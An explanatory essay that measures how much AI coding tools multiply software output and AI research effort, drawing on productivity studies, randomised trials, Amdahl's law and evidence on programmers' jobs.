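# Could AI double the world's software engineering, or multiply AI research ten-fold or a thousand-fold?

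## What do these multipliers measure?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do a growing share of the work of programmers, including the programmers and researchers who build AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI systems already write most of the code inside the leading AI companies. People often use round multipliers to describe where this might lead, such as AI that doubles the world's software engineering, or that multiplies the research effort going into AI by ten or by a thousand. Research effort means the total work going into AI research, measured as the number of skilled human researchers it would take to do it. If the AI systems at a company with 1,000 researchers added as much work as those people do, the company's research effort would double.

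Alan Turing speculated in 1951 about the idea behind the two larger multipliers, and his contemporary I. J. Good supplied the argument in the mid-1960s. Good reasoned that a machine more intelligent than any person could design better machines than people can, and that those machines could design better ones still. "There would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", he wrote. Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) quote this line at the start of *When AI Builds AI*, their report on an expert workshop. They found that some observers see today's tools as the start of Good's loop, while others see them as closer to modern programming languages or the spreadsheet, which made people faster without causing an intelligence explosion.

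Few researchers would now call Good's conclusion unquestionable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) build models in which it can fail, because new ideas get harder to find or because the loop runs short of chips, data or human judgement. In these models, whether progress could keep accelerating by itself depends on quantities that researchers have to measure. This is hard, partly because they must first decide which quantity a multiplier refers to.

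### Activity, output, effort and progress

Suppose ten engineers at an AI company write the software that screens text before a model trains on it. The company gives them coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test code with little supervision, and soon each engineer adds eight times as many lines of code a day as before. This eightfold rise measures activity, and it is close to a real figure that Cunningham and colleagues cite from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for the period from 2024 to the second quarter of 2026.

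Output is the number of working filters that the rest of the company uses. Suppose this has only doubled, because the agents write longer code than a person would and some of the new filters weren't needed. Effort is the number of engineers the company would have needed to get the same filters without the agents. That is about twenty, so the multiplier on effort is about two. Progress is how fast the company's models improve. Cleaner text is one of many things that affect this, so twice as many filters might speed up improvement by 5%, or not at all if the quality of the text wasn't limiting the models.

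So the same team, in the same month, has a multiplier of eight, two, or barely more than one, depending on what is measured. Activity is by far the easiest to count, so it is tempting to use it as a stand-in for the rest. In the sense that matters to people outside the profession, doubling the world's software engineering means doubling its output. The factors of ten and a thousand are multipliers on research effort, which is an input. A separate equation relates a multiplier on effort to one on progress, and the two can differ widely.

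### Compared with what?

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, ask how many weeks an AI company would need, without any AI system from after 2024, to make as much progress in algorithms as it would make in one week with such systems. If it would need five weeks, AI has multiplied progress by five. In both cases, they assume no large increase in computing power.

METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, instead used the earlier period of 2018 to 2024 as its baseline. In a pilot forecasting study, it described a future in which a year's progress at that period's pace takes four months, a threefold speed-up. METR's measure of progress also counts gains from greater spending on computing power, so a company could in principle reach that speed by buying hardware faster, with no help from AI.

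The gap between these baselines can be large. Suppose the filtering team grew from ten people to 25 over the year, while the agents doubled what each person gets done. Effort is then five times what it was a year earlier, but only twice what the same 25 people would manage without the agents, and only that doubling is due to AI. Hiring on this scale is plausible. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at frontier companies, those that train the most capable models, grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025.

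Measuring what AI adds requires the first kind of baseline, the same world without AI. Nobody can observe that world, so researchers have to estimate it by running a trial that randomly assigns who gets the tools, or by asking people to guess how they would manage without them.

The word "adds" is also ambiguous, since it can refer to all AI tools together or to the newest model alone. Cunningham and colleagues show how much the two can differ with an example based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown any gain from AI on engineering tasks. Engineers at Anthropic have since estimated their total gain from using Claude at about fourfold, though Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high.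 Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. On these figures, Anthropic could truthfully say both that AI had quadrupled its engineers' productivity and that its latest model had raised it by 9%.

### How AI research works

Frontier companies mostly divide the work between research scientists, who come up with hypotheses, design experiments and decide which ideas get computing power, and research engineers, who write the code, keep the experiments running and fix what breaks. Toner and colleagues, who draw this distinction, add that the jobs overlap and that there is not yet a widely accepted picture of how researchers spend their time. How they spend it matters because the effect of speeding up one task depends on how much of the total work that task takes up.

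A researcher thinks of an idea, such as a new order in which to present the training text. An engineer codes it and debugs it on a tiny model. The team then trains one small model with the change and one without it, and if the change helped, tries it at a larger scale. A few ideas reach the main training run, which produces the model the company will release. In the typical month that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe, each team does about one small training run a week, and the chips run one team's experiment while another team writes code. Main runs take much longer, and the longest current ones last three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues.

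All of this uses computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into the main run, experimental compute goes into the trial runs before it, and inference compute runs existing models, whether they are answering customers or writing code for the company's own researchers. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's sketch, most of a company's compute goes into the main run. By contrast, Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. They found no public data on the share of research spending that goes to inference.

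If experiments take that much of the compute, a company with unlimited researchers might still have to wait for chips. The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected this, though they also thought abundant AI labour could get considerably more out of each experiment by designing it better.

The process largely produces gains in algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It doubles when half the compute is enough. By one simple version of the measure, from Cunningham and colleagues, the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Estimates that include more of the training process are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year,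 with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute, so a company that doubles its chips and triples its efficiency has six times as much effective compute as before.

Efficiency gains compound, so a multiplier on the pace of progress has a larger effect than its size suggests. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, fitting three years of progress into one improves it 10 × 10 × 10, or a thousandfold.

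The measure has weaknesses. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) points out that "a given level of capability" seems to depend on which benchmark one picks. A more awkward problem, raised by Epoch AI, is that the size of a gain can depend on the size of the model. In one set of experiments, switching from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, on which today's language models are based, cut the compute needed by a factor of 6.3 at a small scale and 26 at a scale thirty times larger. Some of the apparently steady flow of new ideas may therefore be a few old ideas saving more compute as computers grow. Epoch AI also suspects that better data accounts for much of the rest. Efficiency is still a useful measure, but when someone says that progress has doubled, it is reasonable to ask how they know.

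### The size of the two workforces

The world has somewhere between 20 and 50 million software developers, depending on who counts as one. SlashData's *Global Developer Population* gives 48.4 million, including amateurs, for the third quarter of 2025, based on its own surveys, employment statistics and activity on code-sharing sites. At the start of 2025 SlashData's total was about 47 million, of whom 36.5 million were professionals, according to Bilic Arar's *There are 47 Million Developers in the World*. JetBrains' *Developer Ecosystem* puts professionals at only 20.8 million in 2025. JetBrains includes a broad range of jobs, among them database administrators, testers and even statisticians, so the two firms presumably differ over how much programming makes somebody a professional.

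JetBrains' series of developer counts begins at 14.1 million in 2019. At the series' rate of growth, the number of developers doubles in about eleven years without AI, which is another reason to state the baseline.

Frontier AI research employs far fewer people than software engineering. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* puts the number of human researchers at "probably under 10,000", and Chan and colleagues speak of "thousands" at the frontier companies. Such figures date quickly because staff numbers have been growing fast. If we take 10,000 as a round upper figure, ten times the research effort is the work of 100,000 researchers, and a thousand times is the work of 10 million. That is about as many scientists as 80,000 Hours counts worldwide across all fields, but fewer than the 20 to 50 million extra developers needed to double software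 engineering by hiring. A thousandfold increase is therefore extreme relative to the size of the field, but much less extreme as an amount of labour.

### The limit set by work that stays slow

Suppose an engineer spends 40 hours on a task: 20 writing code and 20 on everything else, such as working out what to build, waiting for results and getting colleagues to agree. If an AI tool makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes two hours, the rest still takes 20, and the whole task takes 22. The speed-up is 40/22, or about 1.8. If the coding took no time, the speed-up would be 2.

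The general rule follows directly. Call the original time 1, let s be the share of it that gets faster, and let k be how many times faster it gets. The new time is the untouched part, 1 − s, plus the accelerated part, s/k. Dividing the old time by the new gives

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about adding processors to a computer. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the same structure to people working with AI agents. However large k becomes, the overall speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − s). *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from chip design in which a tool makes 20% of the work 20 times faster. The whole job gets only 1.235 times faster, and an infinitely fast tool would make it 1.25 times faster.

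Given this ceiling, AI can reach a factor of F only if s, the share of the work it speeds up, is at least 1 − 1/F.

| Target factor | Smallest share that must get faster | What may stay slow in a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 20 hours |
| 10 | 90% | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 2.4 minutes |

These shares are minimums because they assume the accelerated work takes no time. If that work instead becomes 20 times faster, a factor of 2 requires accelerating 52.6% of the work and a factor of 10 requires 94.7%, while a factor of 1,000 is impossible even if all the work is accelerated. For each week the work used to take, a factor of 2 leaves people half a week, and a factor of 1,000 leaves them barely enough time to read a summary and approve it.

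The share s is measured in working time before the tool arrived, so it can differ from the share of code that AI writes. Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote over 80% of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026. If coding used to fill half the week, and lines of code were proportional to hours, s would be 0.4 rather than 0.8, and the ceiling would be 1.67.

Usually AI speeds up several tasks by different amounts. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives a formula for this case, which divides each task's share of the original time by that task's speed-up and adds the results to get the new total time. For example, a researcher might spend half the week coding, 30% reading and analysing, and 20% making decisions. If AI makes coding ten times as fast and reading and analysis twice as fast, but doesn't speed up decisions, the same work would take 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.4 of a week. The overall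 speed-up is 2.5, and decisions take up half of the new total time.

The formula assumes a fixed mix of tasks done one after another, but real work is more flexible. People with a fast tool do more of what the tool is good at, as *The Novelty Bottleneck* notes, so a team may produce many more routine programs without finishing any difficult one much sooner. A company can also reorganise its work. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding 100 times faster would make AI progress about five times faster. By the formula alone, that would require coding to make up 81% of the work, but they reach five partly by supposing that the company would change how it uses its chips. Once code takes almost no time to write, the company has less need to keep several projects going so that one can run experiments while another is still programming, and it can give the compute to the best projects.

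## How close is AI to doubling the world's software output?

Most programmers already use AI. In a 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, over 70% of developers said they used it every day, and Google's DORA report put adoption at 90% in 2025. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures. With adoption this high, doubling the world's software output now depends mostly on how much AI increases each developer's output. Estimates of that effect range from a decrease to more than a doubling, and much of the variation comes from differences in what researchers counted.

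Most of them counted steps in software development on GitHub, the dominant platform for sharing code. A programmer there saves a small bundle of changes as a commit. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the shared code, and another developer usually reviews it before somebody merges it. Each project is stored in a repository, and its developers occasionally package the code into a numbered release for people to use. Releases are closer to finished output than commits and pull requests, which measure activity.

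### Twice as many pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A study by He and colleagues used the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

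That factor compares the company with its own past, so it includes the effects of everything else that changed. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared each developer's number of pull requests before and after starting to use the tools, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same in those months. If everyone's number rose by 10% in a given month, only a rise beyond 10% would count as an effect of AI for a developer who adopted it that month. They estimate that AI had multiplied pull requests by about 1.46 by April 2026.

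The true figure could be higher, because better models reached the whole company at once and the method attributes such company-wide gains to the passage of time instead of to AI. It could also be lower, because developers chose when to adopt, and two stricter statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, with weak statistical support. He and colleagues are more confident that the effect is positive than they are about its size.

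The records suggest that engineers didn't meet the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and developers submitted more than twice as many new features and bug fixes. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. But these figures don't show that the extra code was useful, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the additional bug fixes repaired old defects or ones that AI had just introduced.

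Conditions at the company also favoured large gains from AI. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, it had many new repositories, and its management pushed hard for adoption. Adoption raised the number of pull requests by 44% in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, an effect too small to distinguish from zero. Age may not fully explain this difference, because the newer repositories also use more modern technology. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. He and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for the industry, which seems right for companies using the same generation of tools.

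### From code to released software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, before the tool could have affected the comparison. They studied three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as a person types; agents that edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work on a task independently and then submit a pull request. The table gives the combined effect of all three.

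| What they counted | Multiplier after adoption |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Repositories worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

AI is less than a third of the way to doubling the world's software output as measured by the number of releases, although it more than doubled the number of lines of code long ago.

Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, so their output could rise even if the tool doesn't help. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two products without AI. Commits rose sharply for a few weeks after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, then fell back to normal. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software that may itself save time, commits settled 23% higher. After they adopted AI agents that work alongside a developer, commits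 settled 109% higher, so busyness can account for only a small part of that rise.

The figure for releases is less certain than the one for commits. It covers only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tools, and it varies a lot between products. Releases rose by 29% among users of Claude Code but hardly at all among users of the comparable agents from GitHub and OpenAI. Demirer and colleagues don't estimate any effect on releases for the most autonomous agents. Their data also cover only public repositories, which leaves out the software that companies write for themselves. Releases vary in size too, so if they now contain more than they used to, output has risen by more than 30%.

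Still, the pattern of shrinking gains is hard to explain away, and Demirer and colleagues offer a model of how it arises. At each stage, developers combine what the previous stage produced with some work of their own, such as checking that a set of changes belongs together. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is below 1, the inputs are complements, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of the other. If the previous stage delivers A times as much and the human work stays the same, the output of the next stage rises by a factor of

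gain = (θ × A^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution and θ is the percentage rise in a stage's output when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%. The researchers fitted both numbers to the results for autocomplete, which helps only with writing code, and got σ = 0.25 and θ = 0.75. That makes ρ equal to −3.

Autocomplete users produced about 3.3 times as many lines as before. Applying the formula five times, once for each step from lines to releases, predicts 9.1% more releases, close to the measured 10.2%. If the tool produced unlimited code, the same calculation would predict only 9.5% more releases. In this model, autocomplete had already achieved nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster, so any further gain has to come from help with the later stages.

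Coding agents provide some of that help. They raised releases by about 20% on top of autocomplete, more than the model predicts for a tool that only writes code. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. It holds the human work at later stages fixed, but real developers can use some of the time they save on coding to review code. So I would not treat 9.5% as a strict upper limit, even for autocomplete.

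The gains are smaller again when measured by software released to the public. Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four marketplaces. Apple's App Store added 30,000 to 50,000 apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000. New apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline, and new programs on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software, did not accelerate.

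The rate of new iPhone app releases has already doubled, but total use of new apps hasn't risen. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found that the totals were flat or falling on Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no more attention to give, and the data don't show which. Either way, the number of programs can double while users end up with about as much useful software as before.

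Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method. In *Who Is Using AI to Code?*, they trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. AI can evidently write a large share of the code without adding much to the total amount.

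### What developers report, and what trials measured

Counting releases misses quality improvements and work that never reaches GitHub. Surveys can capture both. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much more valuable their work was because of AI. The median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the question's wording. One version asked how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

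The same people gave a median estimate of 3 times for the gain in speed. METR expected this gap, because people take on tasks they would otherwise have skipped when AI makes them quick. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken a week by hand, but this adds little value if the project hardly needed a dashboard. The gain in value is therefore a better guide to the world's software output than the gain in speed.

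There are good reasons to discount even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to reply. METR's own staff, who know how badly people misjudge these effects, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

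METR's caution stems from a randomised trial it ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they were allowed to use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). The developers believed AI was making them faster, and their estimates were off by about 40 percentage points on average.

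The slowdown result is out of date, since it concerns early-2025 tools used by people who knew their code very well. The finding that people misjudged their own working time is still relevant. If they could be wrong by that much, a survey median of 2 deserves some suspicion.

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer tools. METR (2026) reports data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits took 4% less. These are speedups of about 1.22x and 1.04x, but both confidence intervals include zero effect.

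METR considers these numbers unreliable and probably too low, because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some declined to join, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour may also have contributed. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. The trial therefore left out the tasks that AI would speed up most. Some developers also ran several agents at once and could no longer say how long any one task had taken.

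### Why passing the tests isn't enough

Scores on coding benchmarks suggest much larger gains than any of these studies. One reason is that a benchmark usually accepts any code that passes automated tests, while a software project has further requirements. Parker Whitfill and three colleagues at METR (2026) measured the difference on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source projects. They asked four maintainers of three of those projects to review 296 AI-written pull requests without telling them who or what had written the code.

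Maintainers disagree with one another, and even with their own past decisions, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. The researchers then divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. After this adjustment, about half of the AI code that had passed the tests was still not good enough to merge. Some of it was badly written or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other parts of the program, and some failed to fix the problem.

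The agents had a single attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally get comments and try again. Whitfill and colleagues think that better instructions could fix many of the faults, and they don't claim to have found a basic limit on what agents can do. The newest model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also a year old. The result does show that someone has to read the code, find out which half is usable, and send the rest back, which is work that benchmark scores leave out.

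### Who reviews the code?

At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month.

The company coped mainly by having people review less. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%.

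Open-source projects seem to have made a similar adjustment, with less planning. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that maintainers close most pull requests co-written with AI without explicit review, and that contributors with little stake in the code get theirs approved faster than core members do. When people do review AI code, it may take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations which found that AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds of review than human code, although He and colleagues found no such difference at their company.

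Whether review will keep limiting output depends on how much of it people can safely hand over to AI. The early signs from the company are encouraging. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they weren't unusually likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks. But many defects take longer than that to surface, and the team may end up with code that none of them understands. If AI reviewers catch what people would have caught, one of the main limits on software output largely disappears. Otherwise, the company will lose some of its increased output to later work on problems that review missed.

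This problem may also appear in broader data. DORA's research links AI adoption to both faster software delivery and more instability, according to the blog post *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*.

### What a worldwide doubling would take

Suppose that developers who use AI account for a share a of the world's software output, measured before they had the tools, and that AI multiplies their finished output by g. Everyone else produces what they did before. World output then changes by a factor of

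1 + a × (g − 1)

Total output doubles if half of developers use AI and produce three times as much (1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2), or if all of them use it and produce twice as much. At 90% adoption, each user would have to produce 2.11 times as much for total output to double, and at 70% adoption, 2.43 times as much.

| Gain in finished output per user | 70% of developers use AI | 90% use AI | All use AI |
|---|---|---|---|
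| 1.3 (releases, Demirer and colleagues) | 1.21 | 1.27 | 1.3 |
| 1.4 (low survey median, METR) | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.4 |
| 2 (high survey median, METR) | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3 |

The top row uses the best evidence about finished software, and it implies that AI has raised world output by roughly 20 to 25%. The row for a twofold gain comes close to a doubling, but only if the developers in a small and probably enthusiastic sample judged their own gains correctly and are typical of tens of millions of others.

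Even the top row may overstate the effect of the tools it describes. Demirer and colleagues average the percentage gains of individual developers, and they found larger gains in commits among less active ones. In an example based on theirs, one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%. If gains in releases follow the same pattern, total output rises by less than 30% even among users.

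The opposite error is also likely, because the tools have improved since. Demirer and colleagues found that people who adopted agents during 2025 gained more from them over the following months. They attribute this mainly to better models, because the gains from autocomplete, whose underlying model hardly changed during their study, didn't grow as much. A study by He and colleagues instead found that gains rose with each developer's accumulated use, from 12% at adoption to about double after nine months, but it couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models. Gains from practice should level off once everyone has had a year or two with the tools, while gains from better models can continue for as long as the models improve. METR's respondents expect larger gains, with a median forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

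To get from 1.3 to 2, AI would have to save a lot of time outside coding. By the speed-up formula, it would have to accelerate at least half of all the work. Much of the work besides coding is review and testing, which agents are starting to take over. Deciding what to build may be harder to hand over, since it depends on what customers want and what several departments can agree to. The unused apps in Apple's store suggest that many people can now build a program without having worked out what is worth building.

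Maintenance also limits how much AI can raise output. The small gain in the company's older repositories suggests that AI will help less in organisations whose programmers mainly maintain old systems. Shipping more features also creates more maintenance, because a team that ships twice as many this year has twice as many new ones to keep working next year.

The calculation leaves out people who weren't already developers. Demirer and colleagues exclude tools such as Replit and Lovable, which let people with no training build programs by describing them. A shop owner who makes her own booking system adds to the world's software but isn't counted in any of these studies. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how much such software exists or how much it is used.

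### Growth before AI

Software output was already growing before AI, because there were more programmers every year and their tools kept improving. By JetBrains' count, the number of professional developers was growing by about 6.7% a year, which by itself would double output in about eleven years. The effect of better tools is harder to measure. If they added 2% a year, which is purely an assumption, output would have doubled in about eight years.

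Activity on GitHub provides a rough check. Demirer and colleagues show that monthly merged pull requests and new public repositories both grew roughly linearly from 2019 to 2024, then rose well above their earlier trends from early 2025, as coding agents spread. Merged pull requests rose further above trend than new repositories did, as one would expect if the gains shrink as work gets closer to finished software.

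An AI gain of 21% to 27% equals three to four years of growth in the number of developers at that historical rate. That is a large effect for tools that mostly arrived within about four years, especially if most of it came from the agents of 2025. To double output over four years, AI would have to add about 19% a year, nearly three times the profession's growth rate.

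## What would a world with twice the software engineering look like?

If AI doubled what every programmer could produce, employers could keep all their programmers and build twice as much software, or keep half of them and build the same amount as before. Their choice depends mostly on how much more software people want when it gets cheaper.

### Twice the software or half the engineers

Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly how many percent more of something people buy when its price falls by 1%. Demand is elastic if the figure is above 1 and inelastic if it is below 1.

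Suppose 1,000 engineers build 1,000 custom business programs a year, at $100,000 each. AI then doubles each engineer's output. Wages stay the same and competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, so the price halves. If the elasticity of demand is ε, customers order 2^ε times as many programs. Each engineer builds twice as many, so the number of engineers needed is multiplied by 2^(ε − 1).

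With an elasticity of 1.5, orders rise to about 2,830 programs, which take 1,414 engineers to build, about 400 more than before the tool. Customers spend 41% more in total, although each program costs half as much. With an elasticity of 0.5, orders rise to only 1,414 programs, which 707 engineers can build, so about 300 jobs disappear. At an elasticity of exactly 1, output doubles and employment doesn't change.

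The elasticity of demand for an industry's products can change over time. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) studied two centuries of data on American textiles, steel and cars. Demand was highly elastic at first, so jobs grew along with productivity for a century or more. Once people had most of the cloth and steel they wanted, further gains in productivity reduced employment.

It isn't clear which stage software has reached. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) raised the possibility that cheaper code could increase demand for custom software so much that companies would hire more engineers. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which lower costs make new uses of software worthwhile, and treats the size of the effect as an open empirical question. The effect probably differs by type of software. Many new phone apps have almost no users, which suggests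 that consumers' attention limits their demand. A hospital or a haulage firm, however, may have dozens of processes that it would automate at half the price.

An elasticity above 1 protects jobs if AI makes human engineers more productive, but it may not be enough if AI fills whole positions. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a job market in which AI workers compete with people for the same jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points, mainly because employers hired fewer people. At 4, it rose by only 0.7 points because firms grew enough to employ both. The numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but demand must grow faster to protect people's jobs when AI can take the new ones too.

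### What has happened to programmers' jobs

The best evidence on software jobs comes from *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (2026), in which Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code on GitHub. Firms that adopt AI early tend to be growing faster anyway, which would skew a simple comparison with other firms, so Raymond and Dillon used the dates when firms were due to review their GitHub contracts. Firms had set these schedules before GitHub launched Copilot, its AI assistant, for businesses in January 2023, and a review was a convenient time to buy it.

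A year after a review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still awaiting theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. For firms that adopted Copilot because of the review, this implies a 29% fall in quarterly technical hiring, from about 55 people to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40%, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Firms didn't lay off more people, and their technical headcount didn't detectably change.

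If demand for software inside these firms had been very elastic, they should have hired more engineers. But the data end in mid-2025, and until then Copilot mostly suggested code and answered questions, so it may not have made finished software much cheaper. The people these firms didn't hire may also have found work at smaller companies. And AI was only one reason for the weak job market, since monthly hiring rates fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024 even at firms that never adopted Copilot.

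Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, studied a much wider range of occupations using American payroll records up to June 2026. They found no widespread job losses. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% after November 2022 in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI, and grew by about 10% in the rest. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. As at Raymond and Dillon's firms, the change came from reduced hiring.

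Remote work is the main rival explanation for the fall in junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, point out that the occupations most exposed to AI are largely jobs people can do from home, and that beginners are harder to supervise and learn more slowly at a distance. They analysed 243 million new hires in four countries from 2017 to 2025. When they estimated the effects separately, exposure to AI and exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of hires. When they estimated them together, the effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

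The timing also raises doubts that AI caused the decline in junior hiring. David Deming, a Harvard economist quoted in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), thinks it began about six months before the release of ChatGPT.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this explanation with Lambert and Schindler's own measure of remote work. Controlling for it only narrowed the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations from 18 percentage points to 15. Controlling for education instead cut the gap to 9 points. Controlling for education, remote work and interest rates together cut it to 8 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They say education might be an alternative explanation or the channel through which AI has its effect, and they don't claim to have measured a causal effect.

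Remote work probably explains part of the general decline in junior hiring. But it doesn't explain Raymond and Dillon's finding well, because the date of a firm's contract review should be unrelated to how many of its staff work from home.

Graduates as a whole have not had an unusually bad year. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined American survey data for June to August 2026, when the new graduating class was looking for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 didn't spike relative to earlier summers or rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no statistically significant increase in 2026.

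These results are compatible with a fall in junior programming jobs, because a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a maths teacher isn't unemployed, and programmers are a small part of any graduating class. So the evidence indicates that large companies are hiring fewer beginners to write code, but it doesn't show that companies are replacing half their engineers.

### What a doubling would add to the economy

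Economists have a standard approximation for the effect of one sector's productivity on the whole economy:

gain in total output ≈ the sector's share of the economy × ln(productivity multiplier)

If software engineering makes up 3% of the economy, doubling its productivity gives a one-time increase in output of about 2% (0.03 × ln 2 ≈ 0.02). If the doubling took four years, growth would be about half a percentage point higher in each of those years and would then return to its earlier rate.

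The 3% is only an illustration, and it is probably too high for the work of engineers alone. JetBrains and SlashData count about 21 to 37 million professional developers worldwide, or 0.6% to 1% of the roughly 3.5 billion workers. If developers earn three times the average, which is a guess, they receive about 2% to 3% of all pay. Labour's weight in American output is about 0.6, according to Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Applying that figure worldwide gives developers' work a share of 1.1% to 1.9%, so doubling it would add between 0.7% and 1.3% to output. Labour productivity in the United States grew by around 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, so even the higher estimate is less than one year of growth at that rate.

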